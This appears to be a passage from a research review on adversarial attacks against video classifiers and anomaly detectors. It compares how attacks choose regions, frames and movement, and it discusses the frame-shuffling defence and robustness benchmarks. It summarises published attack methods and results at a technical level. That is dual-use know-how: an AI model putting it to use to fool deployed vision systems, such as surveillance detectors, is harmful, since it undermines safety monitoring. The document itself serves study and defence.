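In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack with Multigranular Spatiotemporal Attention for Video Action Recognition*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) use attention in a different sense from DINO. Their attack, MSANet, has a module that selects and strengthens both spatial regions and frames, first coarsely and then finely. It combines this module with PGD to seek perturbations small and smooth enough to escape notice. They tested it on two action-recognition networks, TDN and TSM, with UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and report that it is effective compared with earlier work.

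Because the module chooses regions and frames together, MSANet's overall performance is weak evidence of how much spatial attention contributes on its own. Separating the two would require running the same attack on the same frames, using a mask of equal area from a detector or a saliency map.

No published study appears to have compared saliency maps, object detectors and attention for finding the region in a video attack, although Cao and colleagues combine a segmentation network with Grad-CAM in theirs.

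The choice of localiser probably matters most for actions that classifiers recognise largely from the background. For "presenting weather forecast", a detector would put the mask on the presenter, while Grad-CAM might put it on the map behind them.

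## When does time matter more than the choice of region?

In FrameShield, the way a distorted region moves matters more than where it starts. Holding the region still lowered AUROC under attack by 15 to 24 points, while starting it at a random place lowered it by 9 to 11. AUROC differed by only 4 to 5 points between the best and worst localisers. Results for attacks on action recognition are more mixed. Choosing the best single frame to perturb raised the success rate from 48% to almost 100% on one convolutional network but hardly helped on a recurrent network. In the 2019 heuristic attack, the spatial mask saved more queries than frame selection did.

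### Moving the distorted region

FrameShield trains its detector partly on normal videos in which a distorted rectangle moves along a smooth curve. Nafez and colleagues also tried keeping the rectangle in place with new distortions in every frame, and moving it to random positions. Each cell below gives AUROC when the full test set is attacked, then when only the abnormal videos are.

| Movement of the region | TAD | ShanghaiTech | MSAD |
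|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curved path | 77.2 / 30.0 | 87.1 / 61.9 | 76.2 / 60.2 |
| Random jumps | 64.1 / 21.8 | 75.2 / 45.8 | 62.7 / 43.5 |
| None | 53.2 / 9.7 | 72.4 / 28.8 | 58.9 / 31.2 |

On the full test sets, training with a stationary distortion scored 20 points lower on TAD and 5 points lower on MSAD than training on pseudo-labels alone, with no distortion. The detector may have learned to look for garbled patches that never move, which real accidents and fights don't contain. On abnormal videos alone, however, the stationary version scored higher than pseudo-labels, by 2.6 points on TAD and 9.5 on MSAD.

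Random jumps, which add movement without continuity, recover only part of the loss: 10.9 of the 24.0 points on TAD, but just 2.8 of 14.7 on ShanghaiTech and 3.8 of 17.3 on MSAD.

Anomaly detection probably makes this result more likely. An anomaly in surveillance footage is often an ordinary object that moves in the wrong way, such as a car that swerves into another lane, so Nafez and colleagues designed the distortion to imitate abrupt changes of speed and sudden interruptions of movement. The loss from removing movement is largest on TAD, the traffic dataset. Action labels seem to depend less on movement, since shuffling the frames of clean videos hardly affected the accuracy of the I3D network.

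The comparison between movement and region is also uneven, because changing the localiser changes only the rectangle's starting point, while removing the path changes its position in every later frame. The random path may move the rectangle off the object within a few frames. The random-region test kept the path and the movement tests kept the Grad-CAM starting point, so it is unknown how much the region would matter without movement.

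Some of the loss occurs even without an attack. Keeping the region in a fixed position lowered AUROC on clean videos by 7.0 to 7.3 points, which is 30% to 50% of the drop under attack.

### How a change to one frame spreads

An attacker can also exploit time in a recurrent network. A change to frame 1 alters the memory that the network carries forward, which affects how it processes frame 2 even if frame 2 is clean.

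Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, built a white-box attack around this effect. It solves

minimise λ Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂ − L(F(x + E), y),

where Eₜ is the change to frame t, ‖Eₜ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, and λ sets how strongly the attack favours small changes. The sum of the frame lengths is called the l2,1 norm, and it pushes the attack towards few frames. Take a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4 over the whole clip. If it sits in one frame, the sum is 4. If it is spread evenly over four frames, each has a length of 2 and the sum is 8. An ordinary Euclidean penalty would be 4 in both cases.

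On 40-frame clips from UCF-101, the perturbation gathered in the opening frames and faded to almost nothing by the end. The network still gave wrong labels to the late, nearly clean frames. Wei and colleagues then tested the spread directly by allowing changes only in the first few frames:

| Frames perturbed, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
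| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The last column is probably an average over the perturbed frames. If it were an average over the whole clip, the single perturbed frame would change by about 77 brightness steps per pixel, but Wei and colleagues say that frame looks the same as the original. Perturbing fewer frames also saves computing time. One iteration took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

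A rough calculation shows why the opening frames are the best place. Suppose the recurrent layer keeps 90% of a disturbance from each frame to the next, and the network averages its outputs over 40 frames. A disturbance in the first frame then adds up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁹ ≈ 9.9

frames' worth of effect, while the same disturbance in the last frame counts once. The effect does wear off. In one example with eight perturbed frames, the network labelled the last four frames of the clip correctly again.

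Transfer between networks fits this account reasonably well. Perturbations of the first 20 frames, made on one recurrent network, fooled other recurrent networks on 82% to 97% of videos. They fooled a network with average pooling in place of the recurrent layer on only 67% to 77%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the pooling network's lack of memory. But the attack doesn't require memory, since perturbations made on the pooling network itself fooled it on 87.3% of videos with half of each clip left clean.

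### Choosing the best single frame

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) searches for the best single frame to perturb. Its white-box attack, DeepSAVA, adds noise to that frame and warps it by moving each pixel a short distance. The attack keeps the altered frame close to the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods and equals 1 for identical images.

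Trying every frame would take a full attack per frame, so DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation:

1. Pick a frame, attack it, and record the final loss.
2. Use the losses so far to estimate which frame promises the largest improvement.
3. Attack that frame and repeat until the trials run out, then keep the best frame.

In a test on 100 videos, this fooled the networks as often as an exhaustive search did, but took 16 seconds per video instead of 70. The table gives fooling rates when each attack changes one frame out of 40. The first column of results comes from a rerun of the 2018 attack.

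| Network and dataset | 2018 attack, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, UCF-101 | 52.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3, UCF-101 | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| Recurrent, HMDB-51 | 95.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 5.7% | 46.4% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3, HMDB-51 | 45.8% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

The choice of frame makes a large difference only on I3D, where it adds more than 50 points. On the recurrent network, the search mostly picked frames near the start, as the theory of spreading disturbances would predict. On I3D, the best frame varied from video to video. Mu and colleagues suggest that I3D depends on the structure of the whole video and that some frames matter more than others.

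Another possibility is that the first frame is an unusually poor target on I3D. A 3D filter slides along the time axis, so a frame in the middle of the clip falls inside more filter positions than the first frame. The table compares the best frame with the first, and a random middle frame might close much of the gap between them.

The near-perfect success rate also depends on how much distortion the attacker is allowed to cause. When Mu and colleagues set the SSIM limit at 0.98, DeepSAVA fooled I3D on 35.4% of UCF-101 videos with a chosen frame and 16.6% with the first frame. At the looser limit of 0.96, the rates were 96.2% and 51.9%. Choosing the frame roughly doubled the success rate at both limits.

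DeepSAVA always perturbs the entire frame, so these results don't measure the value of choosing a region within it. One full frame out of 40 contains as many pixels as a patch covering 2.5% of every frame. Attacking I3D with such a patch, under the same distortion limit, would show whether it is better to perturb one whole frame or a small part of every frame.

### An attack with no region

The flickering attack of 2021 removes the choice of region altogether. It shifts the colour of each whole frame by a constant amount, so the change at any pixel depends only on the frame and the colour channel:

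δ(frame, row, column, colour) = d(frame, colour).

When an attack applies the same colour shift to every pixel in a frame, a spatial mask has no role in the search. The attacker chooses only 48 numbers for a 16-frame clip, three per frame.

In Kinfu and Vidal's tests, flickering more than halved an undefended network's accuracy, although patches and borders reduced it further. Flickering can fool a network through the tint itself or through its changes over time. Testing the network with one constant tint over the whole clip would separate these effects.

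Mu and colleagues reduced the flicker to a single frame. The colour shift still fooled the recurrent network on 48.5% of UCF-101 videos and 91.9% of HMDB-51 videos, but it fooled I3D on only 1.2% and 0%, respectively. This suggests that a recurrent layer can spread the effect of even a plain tint across frames, while fooling I3D requires a tint that varies over several frames. The evidence on I3D is weak, however, because they tinted the first frame, where DeepSAVA also did badly.

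### Making neighbouring frames disagree

Some recent attacks perturb every pixel and account for time in the loss function. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems built on publicly available video foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The attacker knows the public network but not the task, the training data or the final system.

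The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps and pushes the network's internal features away from their clean values. One of its three loss terms targets time:

L_TC = (1 / (T − 1)) Σₜ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)],

where zₜ is the feature vector of frame t in the perturbed video. Neighbouring frames normally have similar features, so their cosine is close to 1 and the term is close to zero. Raising L_TC makes the video look disjointed to the network.

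Lu and colleagues tested the terms on temporal action detection, in which a system must find each action in a long video and mark when it starts and ends. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which was about 50% on clean videos, and a lower score means a stronger attack. These are averages over four detection systems:

| Loss terms | mAP, I-FGSM | mAP, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean features | 10.98% | 9.93% |
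| Distance and neighbour disagreement | 9.90% | 9.07% |
| Distance and contrastive term | 4.00% | 1.42% |
| All three | 3.32% | 1.23% |

I-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack much like PGD, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to it. Making neighbouring frames disagree lowers mAP by about one point on its own, and by 0.2 to 0.7 points when added to the contrastive term. Most of the benefit comes from the contrastive term, which compares the clean and perturbed features of each frame with those of other frames. That term also involves time, because it worked better on individual frames than on whole videos.

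BMTC, the attack that blends in backgrounds from other videos, keeps the gradients of neighbouring frames similar. This looks like the opposite of what Lu and colleagues do, but it helped more, and removing the term responsible lowered BMTC's average success rate by about 11 points. The two results needn't conflict, because BMTC smooths the gradients that produce the perturbation, which may stop it from fitting one network too closely, while Lu and colleagues disrupt the features that the network computes. But "using temporal consistency" is too vague to explain why either attack works.

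### A printed texture and a moving camera

Time matters more literally when the perturbation is a physical object. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, the attacker prints one texture and attaches it to a flat surface but does not control the camera, so the texture may grow, tilt, drift across the frame or disappear behind a hand.

During training, the attack renders the texture δ into frame t of a video as

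x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ) ⊙ xₜ + Mₜ ⊙ W(δ; Hₜ).

Hₜ is a homography, a mapping that places a flat pattern in the image with the right perspective, and W applies it to the texture. The mask Mₜ marks where the texture is visible in frame t. The sequence of pairs (Hₜ, Mₜ) is the texture's trajectory. Training first makes the features of different attacked videos resemble one another, then lowers the predicted probability of the correct labels.

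The main tests use networks that predict what a person will do next from first-person kitchen videos. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Averaged over three networks, the full attack succeeded on 41.1% of held-out videos. The rate was 36.4% without the first training stage and 39.2% without the second. When the texture was kept at the centre of the image throughout training, the rate fell to 6.6%, barely above the 5.4% for a random texture.

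Trajectories are thus essential to this attack, but they combine movement over time with changes in position, size and angle. A texture trained at the centre has never appeared elsewhere, at another size or from another angle. Even without movement, Karmon and colleagues' patches for single images stopped working after a shift of one pixel. Training on textures that stay still within each video but vary in position, size and angle between videos would show how much of the drop comes from movement.

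A second experiment crossed the content of the videos with the trajectories, using 74 clips per condition and one network, V-JEPA2-L:

| | Trajectories seen in training | New trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Videos seen in training | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| New videos | 43.2% | 28.8% |

New trajectories lowered the success rate by 9 to 14 points, while new videos changed it by less than 3 points in either direction. With 74 clips, each rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the drop for new trajectories is probably real. Real printed textures worked about as well as simulated ones on this network, with success rates of 32.1% for predicting the next action and 28.2% for recognising the current one.

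The tests do not compare different surfaces. An annotator picks a surface flat enough to hold the texture, whether or not it belongs to a salient region. A texture on the object in the person's hand might work better than one on a cupboard door, but it would move more and spend more time hidden.

### Does shuffling the frames stop an attack?

If attacks depend on the order of the frames, changing that order should weaken them. Temporal shuffling is a defence that reorders the frames before classification, on the theory that this disrupts adversarial perturbations more than it disrupts action classifiers.

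Plinskiy and colleagues include shuffling in VCR-Bench. The table gives attack success rates across all the networks. The Korhonen attack comes from research on models that score image quality.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Shuffle frames | 92.8% | 88.0% | 66.3% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 94.6% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 78.1% | 24.5% |
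| Rotate | 79.4% | 67.5% | 16.8% |

Shuffling the frames does almost nothing against the two gradient attacks, and taking a median over neighbouring frames makes things slightly worse. Shuffling helps against the Korhonen attack, but cropping and rotation help much more. In these tests, the attacks were more sensitive to the perturbation's position on the network's pixel grid than to the order of the frames.

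The benchmark may hide an effect of frame order because some of its networks, such as TSN, process each frame separately and average the scores. Shuffling the frames can't change the output of these networks, so including them pulls the average effect of shuffling towards zero.

The attacker may also have adapted to the defence. Plinskiy and colleagues use adaptive attacks where a defence permits them, and shuffling is easy to include in an attack, but the published comparison doesn't mark which results are adaptive. An attacker who optimises through random reorderings will find a perturbation that works in any order. Shuffling could still stop an attacker who doesn't expect it, but it is of limited use once known.

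### Does the way a network combines frames decide its robustness?

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a network combines evidence across frames than on whether it is convolutional or a transformer. Their best example is TAdaFormer, a transformer that adapts its processing to each moment of the video. Attacks against it succeeded 49.5% of the time, the lowest rate among the 19 networks compared.

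Other results in the same comparison make this conclusion doubtful:

| Network | How it handles time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | Adapts its processing over time | 49.5% |
| TSM | Shifts some features between neighbouring frames | 54.9% |
| TSN | Scores frames separately and averages | 58.4% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | Shifts features, then relates all positions and frames | 64.2% |
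| TANet | Adapts its processing over time | 67.0% |
| C2D | Uses 2D filters and pools over frames | 69.2% |
| R(2+1)D | Separates 3D filters into space and time | 76.9% |

TSN has the third-lowest attack success rate even though it combines frames in one of the simplest ways possible. C2D is nearly as simple, but its rate is 11 points higher. TANet and TAdaFormer both adapt their processing over time, yet TANet does much worse. How a network handles time therefore does not predict its place in this table.

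The two versions of TSM best support the claim because they share most of their design. Adding non-local blocks, which let every position in every frame influence every other, raised the attack success rate by 9 points. The wide connections across time may help a perturbation spread, but the blocks also connect distant positions within one frame, so the effect could be spatial.

The gaps are also small for a sample of this size. TAdaFormer classifies about 80 of 100 videos correctly, so the success rate of a single attack has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. Averaging over several attacks reduces this error less than it would if each attack used different videos, because the attacks use mostly the same ones. TAdaFormer's lead of 5.4 points over TSM may be due to chance.

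TAdaFormer's result may also be partly due to attacks that stopped too soon. The attacks ran for 18.9 iterations on average, close to the white-box limit of 20, and changed the video more than attacks on any other network did. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a network can appear robust because an attack had too little time. Rerunning the gradient attacks with 100 or 200 iterations would be an easy way to check this.

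### When frames or regions should matter more

For small perturbations, an attacker can compare choosing frames with choosing a region by the share of the total absolute gradient that each mask contains. Suppose the attacker may change a tenth of a 40-frame clip, which could be four whole frames or a tenth of the area of every frame. If the best four frames contain 15% of the gradient and the best tenth of each frame contains 40%, choosing the region is better by a factor of 2.7. If the best four frames contain 60% instead, it is better to change whole frames.

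The choice of region should usually matter more than the choice of frames when a network processes all frames the same way and the frames look alike. In a clip of someone playing the flute, each frame shows nearly the same scene, so a network such as TSN will be about equally sensitive to all of them. The gradient can still vary greatly across each frame. The number of perturbed frames will matter, but which frames are perturbed should make little difference.

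The choice of frames should matter more when the network gives some frames more influence than others. In a recurrent network, early frames have more influence because their effects persist, so an attacker can target them without searching. On I3D, the best frame depends on the video, so the attacker has to search for it. This search takes little computation with white-box access, but a black-box attacker needs extra queries, which is why selecting frames sometimes increased the total number of queries used by the heuristic attack.

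A physical texture must first keep working as the camera moves. Placing it where the network is highly sensitive helps little if it stops working as soon as the camera turns. Once it works along typical camera paths, the choice of surface may start to matter.

Movement should matter most when the label depends on it. "Opening a door" and "closing a door" can contain the same frames in reverse order, so no region of a single frame can distinguish them. Many Kinetics-400 classes can be recognised from a single frame, so the dataset is poorly suited to testing this. Plinskiy and colleagues have added support for Something-Something V2, a dataset of hand movements whose labels often depend on frame order, but their published results cover only Kinetics-400.
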